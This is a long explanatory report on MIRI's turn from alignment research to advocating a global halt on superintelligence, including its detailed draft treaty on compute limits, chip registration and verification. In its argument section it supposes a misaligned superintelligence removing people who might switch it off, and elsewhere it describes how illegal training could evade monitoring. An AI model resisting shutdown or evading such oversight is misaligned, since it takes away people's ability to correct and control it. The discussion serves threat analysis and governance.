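| Yearly spending, 2019 to 2023 | From $5.4 million (2022) to $7.7 million (2020) |
| Projected spending, 2024 | $5.6 million |
| Expected spending, 2025 | $6.5 million to $7 million |
| Projected reserves, end of 2024 | $16 million |

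MIRI expected these reserves to last just over two years, and it generally aims to have at least two years' worth. It had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but published a short update instead because it did not urgently need funds. It had received major donations in 2020 and 2021, and had saved money by doing less alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy.

MIRI's plans for 2025 are the clearest evidence that it could afford to grow and chose to do so in communications and technical governance. It was enlarging both teams and intended to spend between $0.9 million and $1.4 million more than in 2024.

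But the leaders did not have the December figures when they made their decision. Earlier in 2024 they had expected the reserves to fall below two years' worth by the end of the year. The reserves held up because MIRI spent less than expected and its investments did well, and part of the lower spending may reflect the team's departure. MIRI also did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would support its new work, which was a reason to be careful about any long commitment.

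But MIRI was not acting as if it had to cut costs. It welcomed a new member of its operations staff in the same newsletter that announced the team's departure. MIRI did not give the team's cost separately, but even if keeping the team had cost an extra $1 million in the second half of the year, MIRI would have had about $15 million left. The employee who answered questions about the 2025 fundraiser also wrote that MIRI has allies willing to fund particular projects if it falls short. Soares's and Yudkowsky's loss of confidence, the reason MIRI gave at the time, explains the decision better than its finances do.

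### What happened to other alignment research

MIRI had been reducing its alignment research since late 2020, and the team's departure was the largest visible step in that decline. But on 2 December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it continued "to support some AI alignment research efforts". In the same year, a member of its communications staff, commenting under a forum post by Roko, said that MIRI's research consisted of the new Technical Governance Team's work and "some alignment research (though much less than before)".

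These first-hand statements contradict the claim that MIRI stopped all of its research funding, but they are vague. "Support" could mean salaries for MIRI's staff, grants to people outside it, or both. The separate budgets that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon received in 2023 could have paid for either, but it is not clear whether those budgets still existed at the end of 2024 or what the three had spent them on.

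Vanessa Kosoy, an outside researcher who works on infra-Bayesianism, told Will Petillo in an interview that she began by working on alignment in her free time and posting her ideas on LessWrong. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her. More recently she had also received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, which allowed her to work on the research full time.

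Petillo introduced Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by both organisations, and the two spoke of MIRI's turn to outreach as having already happened. MIRI's support for her therefore seems to have continued after its priorities changed in 2023. Kosoy did not say how much MIRI paid her or how long the arrangement would last. It cannot be confirmed whether MIRI kept paying her, or any other outside researchers it may have supported, after June 2024.

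Such questions are hard to settle from what MIRI publishes. The employee who discussed the 2025 fundraiser said that MIRI publishes some lists of its work and, in some years, a partial breakdown of its budget, but not complete ones. The employee said this was mainly because MIRI wants to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each in detail, rather than because of its old policy of keeping research closed by default, and that MIRI accepts this will put off some donors.

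### Where the researchers went

Demski had no funding when he wrote about his departure in August 2024. He did not expect Patreon to become his main income, but he liked the idea of many people paying him because they valued his work, instead of having to justify it regularly in grant applications. One reader calculated that to earn a full salary, he would need hundreds of subscribers at the highest level he was offering. Other readers urged him to add more expensive levels, and someone soon signed up for one at $500.

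Demski intended to continue his research on tiling, but more openly. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that his time at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been sure what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly by depriving it of feedback, though he acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed. This was only one researcher's impression, but it is first-hand evidence that the loss of outside criticism, which Soares had expected when he introduced the policy in 2018, harmed the research. Demski still thought some research should stay secret, chiefly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

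Supporters of the team tried to find a new institution for it. In the weeks after the announcement, the researchers had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so their advisers planned an umbrella organisation that would handle administration while each researcher worked independently. They set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. According to one person involved, it received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers would probably still have to apply for money separately.

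In 2026, AFFINE held its first alignment seminar, a month-long training retreat for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. The organisers wanted participants to think about the basic difficulties of alignment without pressure to produce results. AFFINE was still looking for money to prepare a second seminar, and hoped eventually to build a hub that could create and support research organisations. It had not become a permanent employer for the former team, which had lacked one in 2024.

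Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the main contributors to *Logical Induction*, left the field. He says he used to work on alignment at MIRI and now works on human intelligence enhancement. He runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes research on using genetics to give future children greater abilities. The project held a conference with more than 100 attendees in June 2025. At least part of its income has come from donations through Manifund, the largest of which was $75,000.

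He may have left MIRI with the Agent Foundations team, but this is not certain. He joined in June 2017, according to MIRI's staff page. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead* reports that after seven years he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anyone is. Seven years from June 2017 would be mid-2024, when the team left, but the figure may be approximate and neither source gives a leaving date.

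His new work is based on the idea that smarter people should be the ones to attempt alignment, which is also the reasoning in the footnote about Soares and Yudkowsky in MIRI's strategy update. He has also argued that a small group of such people might solve the technical problem faster than the whole world could be persuaded to stop building AGI, because the technical problem does not require millions of people to agree. He conceded that alignment might be much harder than he assumed, or international coordination easier.

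Demski and Garrabrant became colleagues again about two years after leaving MIRI. Jeremy Gillen, who was a researcher at MIRI in early 2024, wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni had joined a nonprofit called Resolution. The group plans to hire more experienced researchers, and later interns and junior staff. Gillen wrote that it would continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory.

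In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported the launch of Resolution in June, when it was still called Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, an alignment research organisation. Resolution supports several approaches to alignment at once, in the hope that at least one will give strong grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. It relies heavily on AI systems to speed up the research, and its research directors have considerable freedom over what their groups study and whom they hire.

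It also has far more money than MIRI ever spent in a year. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the philanthropic funder committed $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in total in 2024. The grant covers all of Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and Resolution did not say how much will go to agent foundations.

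Gillen and his colleagues wanted to find out whether AI could speed up their work, but they had some doubts about joining Resolution. Gillen had worried that an organisation devoted to automating research might also help developers build more capable AI. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, and he stressed that joining did not mean endorsing everything else it did. He thought his team's research was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he agreed with MIRI that work to delay or stop the race toward it should generally take priority over technical research.

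## What MIRI does instead: public argument and a draft international agreement

MIRI now works mainly on persuading governments to halt the development of superintelligence and on planning how they could do it. Its communications team argues the case in public, most prominently in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training above a fixed size. The draft gives enough figures for a reader to check parts of it. The agreement would be most effective against large data centres and least effective against small hidden groups of chips and further progress in algorithms.

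### The communications strategy of May 2024

MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024, a month before the Agent Foundations team left. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, said the objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide", meaning the most capable systems of their time. In a footnote, MIRI added that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, and that it wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely.

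Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, save MIRI's credibility and stay well inside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed at once. She replied that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window. She expected the usual legislative bargaining to turn any law meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. In her view, legislators would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children, and a softened message would not make them understand this.

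MIRI also saw a gap to fill, since many other organisations were already building coalitions and making moderate requests. Duleba said many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while, and thought that MIRI, as a newcomer to politics, was very likely making some mistakes.

The strategy also includes a smaller request, which MIRI calls the off switch. MIRI asks governments and AI companies to prepare the means to stop dangerous AI development in case they later decide to. These would include international controls on computing power, strong enough to halt any dangerous project, and procedures for using them quickly. A government could support this without accepting that a halt is necessary now. But the preparations would be substantial, because officials would need to be able to find a project's computers in order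 to stop it.

MIRI mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff. It also hoped to convince some of their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and enough of the public to make regulation attractive to elected politicians. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. It still wanted to argue with very technical audiences, because only they could hold its claims to a high standard.

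Duleba planned to start with material that would stay useful for years, such as a new website and a short book, and to use interviews and social media to lead people to it. She ruled out investing in protests, which she thought other groups did better, and in demonstrating frightening AI abilities. She argued that no one could safely demonstrate the abilities that worried MIRI most, because by the time anyone could, it would be too late. MIRI also wanted a public face other than Yudkowsky, whose limited time and energy were already restricting its work.

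### What a charity may do in politics

MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which lets it publish research and educate the public freely. It may also lobby, that is, urge legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation, as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. It may not campaign for or against candidates for public office.

These rules allow most of MIRI's plan. A book arguing for a treaty is public education, and a charity may comment on rules that government agencies are considering. MIRI (2024) reported that in spring 2024 its Technical Governance Team answered requests for comment from two American agencies and the United Nations. The requests concerned AI models that anyone can download, government purchases of AI, and a UN report on governing AI. MIRI could also ask its supporters to vote with the risk of extinction in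 mind, as it did in the communications strategy, because it named no candidate.

The rules on lobbying by charities would matter more if Congress began to consider a bill for a halt, because MIRI could spend only a limited part of its effort on getting the bill passed. In 2024, a member of its communications staff wrote that MIRI did some work in Washington but that its charitable status limited this.

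### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the short book that Duleba had planned. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's, everyone will die. They do not argue that all possible superintelligence would be deadly, and their remedy is to stop anyone from building it under present conditions.

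The argument builds on Soares's comparison of AI training to evolution. An extremely capable system could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a few of them would lead it to care whether people flourish. MIRI therefore thinks it is much easier to build a powerful system that does not care about people than one that does. Critics dispute this reasoning and say the book presents it too confidently.

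A short book for general readers cannot answer every objection, so MIRI wrote a longer online supplement, arranged by chapter. Some reviewers, for example, think that modern systems may absorb human values from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on. The supplements to chapters 2, 3 and 4 address this objection at length. A reader who wants to judge the argument at its strongest needs the supplement as well as the book.

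Duleba stopped managing the communications team after about a year and a half and helped Yudkowsky write, edit and launch the book. MIRI was still promoting it the following summer. According to *Announcing* (2026), a MIRI newsletter from June, Soares had spoken about the book at Harvard and given long interviews to two British outlets, and the video channel Rational Animations had made a film inspired by chapter 10, on why alignment is so difficult. The book was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. MIRI also offered 1,000 free electronic copies.

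### The draft agreement

The book calls for a halt, and the Technical Governance Team has tried to show how governments could write one into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft in 15 articles, with notes on the drafting choices and on earlier treaties. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise, and expect that governments would in practice divide its contents among several agreements.

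The opening argument is more cautious than the book's. Scher and colleagues agree that developers are not on track to solve alignment, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They add that a government might want one for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the use of AI in weapons. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are much too pessimistic can therefore still accept the case for the agreement.

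The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could change some limits immediately, but those changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

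#### Limits on training

Every party to the draft agreement would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. For legal purposes, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely wait for proof that a system meets this definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

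The main limits concern the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, the small steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. They propose these rules:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 operations without permission.
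- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over its code, its data and an estimate of its size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.
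- Further training of a finished model, known as post-training, is illegal above 10^23 operations. This covers all additional training of models that existed before the agreement.

Leading developers had already exceeded the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because they expected algorithms to improve before any agreement took effect, so that the same number of operations would produce a more capable model. They counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the ceiling in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since developers had released many for anyone to download and no government could recall every copy. The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

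#### Registration and monitoring of chips

A limit on training is useless if a developer can train in secret, so parties would have to keep every large cluster of AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

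Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because a smaller cluster would take impractically long to break the training limit. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit number format, which trades precision for speed. In their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second together. At that rate, the cluster would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, and 7.3 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring begins.

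Scher and colleagues do not say how long an unregistered cluster would take to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 operations. By the same arithmetic, it would take 73 days, which is practical. The registration rule therefore protects the limit on training new models much better than the limit on changing existing ones.

Governments would look for the largest clusters first. In the table, the deadlines and the times to reach 10^24 operations come from an appendix to the draft. The times to reach 10^23 are one-tenth as long.

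| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^23 operations | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 1.2 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 11.7 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 73 days | Year 2 |

If a developer started an illegal run on the day the agreement took force, each deadline would arrive at about the time the run reached the main ceiling, or shortly before, but too late to protect the post-training limit. Governments could reduce this problem by starting early, and Scher and colleagues expect them to be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the agreement begins. The schedule also conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives parties 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster, including the smallest, so negotiators would have to choose between the two.

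Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Most chips could keep running existing AI systems for ordinary users.

Parties would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not track the chips.

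#### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They think it necessary because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computation. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years, and the cluster of 16 H100s could then produce it in 81 days, rather than the two years it would need today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

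The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training AI outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Parties could not fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

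Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, follow where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions have some technical knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that a small group trying a new approach on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

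#### Verification

Inspectors would have to find out what the declared chips are doing as well as where they are. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matches the owner's description. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still let the chips run finished models, because training with the algorithms of 2025 requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

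To catch undeclared work, governments would combine satellite images, electricity records, chip sales, ordinary espionage and reports from insiders. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. A country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have 24 hours to open it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

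These inspections have a serious weakness. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China, as members, could each block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues would also have both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. But if either country suspected the other of cheating, which is the most important case, it would probably have to rely on its spies and on defectors from the other side.

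#### The response to violations

A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up its AI hardware or call for sanctions. The council would again have to agree unanimously, so neither the United States nor China could expect a finding against the other.

The draft also lets parties take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A party could act alone against any country, including one that never joined, if it had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to name its targets publicly and state when it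 would stop, and it could not take territory. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would afterwards judge whether the action was justified.

A country could leave the agreement after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

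The agreement has no fixed end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving related problems for years and largely agreed on how to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

### Whether the agreement would work

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but not necessarily later. Their plan relies on AI development continuing to need thousands of specialised chips. They answer many of the objections themselves, some more convincingly than others.

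#### Algorithms could improve anyway

The ban on research would slow progress but could not stop all of it. Governments could respond to gradual improvement by lowering the limits, and the technical body would test new models to see how capable a model can be with a given amount of computation. Sudden improvements are more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. They concede that the agreement would fail if someone developed an entirely different approach to AI that needed few chips.

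A limit on training does not stop developers from making an existing model more capable by giving it more computation while it works on a problem. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems could not yet contribute enough to AI research for their ordinary use to be dangerous. Once they can, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be harder and more intrusive. In August 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team used its *MIRI TGT Blog* to present a project on what this way of improving models means for limits based on training.

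MIRI argues that governments should act soon, since every year of delay makes the agreement harder to enforce. This is a good argument for hurrying if a halt is necessary. But it also means that the 2025 draft will become outdated, and if governments wait for clear evidence of danger, its limits may no longer prevent that danger.

#### Clusters could stay hidden

Inspectors could not miss the biggest data centres, which use as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which makes the problem worse.

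Rahman (2026), a member of MIRI's staff, later concluded in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the limit on computing power in a single cluster would not by itself prevent training above the draft's ceiling, because developers could combine many small sites. He recommended that governments also limit the memory of unregistered clusters, track individual chips, reward whistleblowers and carry out inspections. He argued that these measures together would restore governments' ability to detect illegal training. The draft's main definition of a covered cluster includes a memory limit for this reason, though one of its appendices still mentions only computing power. Tracking every chip would go further than the draft, which asks parties only for "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of loose chips.

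Another objection is that the necessary technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined several other proposals for international control and found that all depend on unfinished tools, such as reliable meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. The MIRI draft is less exposed to this problem because it would keep human inspectors at the declared sites until better technology was ready. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring inside chips to take another two to five years of development. Starting without it would require countries to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

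#### Enforcement could start a war

A treaty that permits air strikes might cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues, who describe military action as a last resort, reply that governments already use force against dangerous weapons programmes, whatever their treaties say. They think writing the threat down would make it a better deterrent and let the treaty set conditions on the use of force.

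This answer is incomplete. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the earlier cyberattack on its uranium centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data centre in China or the United States would be far riskier, and a promise not to retaliate might be broken. The agreement's threat of force is therefore most believable against weaker countries, while China and the United States, which have the most advanced AI, would be held back mainly by their own fear of superintelligence.

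#### Some countries might refuse to join

The agreement would have to work everywhere, since one superintelligence built outside it would defeat its purpose. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left it and built a bomb.

Scher and colleagues think nearly all countries would follow the United States and China. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members normally couldn't buy them. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but its status is disputed, so it could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A country determined to stay outside would need to build its own supply of advanced chips, which would give others years to notice and respond. This argument is reasonable for most countries,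 as long as building superintelligence still takes large numbers of advanced chips.

The draft agreement does not explain how to get the two leading countries to sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to do so in 2025, but they expected this to change if leaders understood the danger. They also described how governments could approach the agreement in stages, starting with a hotline, information about large data centres and joint research on verification. These early steps resemble MIRI's off switch, and governments might find them useful even if they never agree to a halt. In 2024, MIRI declined to make partial measures like these its main message.

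#### The agreement could help authoritarian governments

Governments would gain the power to monitor researchers, restrict publications and control much of the world's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence would be a far greater threat to freedom, because the few people who controlled an aligned one might become impossible to remove from power. This argument is weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close, since the new powers would begin immediately and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, openness and international oversight as safeguards, but leave most domestic rules to each country.

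### Staff, projects and money in 2025 and 2026

MIRI had to recruit most of the people for this work. According to MIRI, its communications team was just Duleba and Rob Bensinger at the start of 2024. Two writers joined that spring, a former reliability engineer and a longtime supporter with a background in education. MIRI also announced that it was closing the Visible Thoughts Project, a 2021 plan to pay for training data that might make AI models' reasoning easier to see. It had offered more than $1 million but had found nobody to build an organisation around the idea, and the field had moved on.

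The Technical Governance Team began with two people in 2024, and the draft agreement had four authors a year and a half later. In 2026 the team planned a research fellowship for 5 to 20 people, depending on the quality of applicants, according to *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI*. It also had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. This is modest evidence that researchers outside MIRI take the work seriously, because workshops are usually less selective than the conference itself.

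MIRI's leaders also made their case to general and business audiences. MIRI reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper widely read in Congress, urging the United States to lead a global halt. Soares appeared at a meeting of chief executives organised by the broadcaster CNBC, and Bourgon discussed the dangers of advanced AI on Fox News. Staff compiled official Chinese statements on AI governance to answer the common claim that China would never cooperate.

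MIRI has not softened its demand for a halt, but some of its newer work is less narrowly focused than its 2024 strategy. AI StopWatch, a news service it launched in 2026, publishes daily on subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will become more interested in its views on the long-term danger. MIRI also told readers how to register for a march in San Francisco against the AI race, although it had decided in 2024 not to invest in protests itself.

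In December 2025 MIRI held its first full fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million and a matching grant of $1.6 million. The target was slightly less than its expected spending for 2025, so reaching it would have paid for most of another year at that level. In its June 2026 newsletter, MIRI reported "generous donations" that would support "bigger, bolder plans" but gave no amounts, so it is unclear whether it reached the target.

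## The case for turning to policy

MIRI's leaders believed that a campaign for a halt would probably fail, but that it had a better chance than anything else they could do, including their own research. Their argument relies most heavily on the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. They had been close to believing this for at least two years, but they learned only in 2023 that politicians and the public would listen. For someone who accepts the premises, these are good reasons to put policy first, but weaker reasons to close a research team that MIRI could afford. Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that alignment should wait for smarter people better explains the closure.

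### The argument

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, put much of the argument to American senators in three numbered points. MIRI added the rest a month later in its strategy update, and has since restated the premises at length in *The Problem*. It goes as follows:

1. Developers may soon build AI that is smarter than people at almost everything.
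2. If they build it with anything like today's understanding, everyone will die.
3. Researchers will very probably not solve alignment before then.
4. The public and officials have proved more open to the warning than MIRI expected.
5. Persuading governments to agree on a halt is therefore the least unlikely way out.

MIRI expects AI to pass human ability soon after reaching it, because this has happened in narrower fields. In Go, programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI is less certain about timing. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if this were still two decades away.

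MIRI supports the second premise with both Soares's comparison to evolution and an analogy to Stockfish, the leading chess program. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would likewise have reason to remove people who might switch it off or compete with it for resources. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

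MIRI thinks that more money would not make the third premise true. Engineers usually get a new machine to work by letting it fail and trying again. But a theory of how a superintelligence behaves when it could take over can only be fully tested on one that has that chance, and a mistake would then be fatal, so the first attempt has to succeed. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme could recognise a good plan. Its organiser would have to pick out the few experts able to judge proposals from a crowd of people with strong incentives to oversell their own. Those experts would also need the authority to reject every proposal if all were bad. Bourgon told the senators that alignment was probably solvable in principle, but that after more than a decade of work humanity was "nowhere near" solving it and might need several generations.

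### What MIRI pointed to in January 2024

The evidence for the first premise was partly technical. According to MIRI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. These staff already thought AGI might be close, and the models made them think developers might reach it with few or no further advances in algorithms.

MIRI had also polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023 on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, with much of the difference due to one person who answered 52. MIRI did not report how many people took part. The poll shows that the leaders were not alone in thinking time was short, but it is poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, since people who expect it soon are more likely to work at MIRI.

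The rest of the evidence was about how people had reacted. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement. His article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Stewart reported that it led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also spoke out publicly, and MIRI thought their statements had been pivotal.

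In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

Bourgon proposed a government office that could license the most advanced AI development, a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them, and more money to catch chip smugglers. He also wanted an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI, or allow anyone else to, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

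All of this showed that people were paying attention, but not that they would agree to a halt. An article can be widely read without persuading its readers. The one-sentence statement did not call for a halt, and three of the companies whose leaders signed it went on building larger models. Asking about the probability of doom did not commit a senator to any vote. MIRI itself claimed little more, writing of "a glimmer of hope" and saying that public opinion would have to shift further. It also thought that groundwork might be useful later if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed governments.

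MIRI was also guessing that its blunt message would persuade people better than a moderate one. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander remarked that MIRI and the groups that favour gradual measures each believed their sincere opinion was also the better public relations. The events of 2023 are slight evidence for MIRI's view, because an extreme article reached a very large audience, but they don't show whether that audience would stay interested or act.

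### Comparing two small chances

MIRI wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. In its communications strategy a few months later, MIRI called persuading governments "the most viable path". These statements are consistent, because the most viable path can still be unlikely to succeed. Showing that a halt is improbable therefore does not refute MIRI's argument unless another plan is more likely to work.

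MIRI said it changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful about public outreach. It did not put numbers on either change, so the figures below are invented, only to illustrate how the two could work together.

| | Chance that researchers solve alignment in time | Chance that governments agree on a halt in time | Better prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
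| Before either change | 10% | 1% | Research |
| Only hope in research falls | 2% | 1% | Research |
| Only hope in a halt rises | 10% | 4% | Research |
| Both change | 2% | 4% | Halt |

With other numbers, one change could be enough to favour a halt. If research's chance of success had fallen to half a percent, a halt would have been the better prospect even with a 1 percent chance. But MIRI's history suggests that pessimism about research was not enough by itself. Soares gave up on the main engineering programme in December 2020. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day in 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly a joke, but Yudkowsky opened it by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. MIRI still did not make a halt its first aim until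 the following year, after the public had begun to respond.

A comparison of whole plans also leaves out how much MIRI could add to each. Very few people worked on agent foundations, and MIRI was new to politics. Thiergart dissented from the new priorities partly because she thought MIRI was better at research. The leaders could answer that hardly anyone else was openly asking governments for a complete halt, so MIRI could add something unusual there too.

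A small chance of success does not normally rule out a project at MIRI either. The employee who discussed its 2025 fundraiser said that MIRI deliberately tries several things that each have a small chance of working. So it could have campaigned for a halt and kept a small theory group, as it said in January 2024 that it would. To justify closing the group, the leaders had to believe that its chance of success was negligible or that it would take attention away from something better.

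### The premise that matters most

A MIRI staff member, answering comments on the MIRI strategy update, said they were comfortable assuming that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that without this assumption they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". If people could safely use AI for concrete engineering but could not yet trust it with humanity's long-term future, the staff member would want someone to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Even a partial solution to alignment could therefore reverse MIRI's advice, from stopping the technology to building it first.

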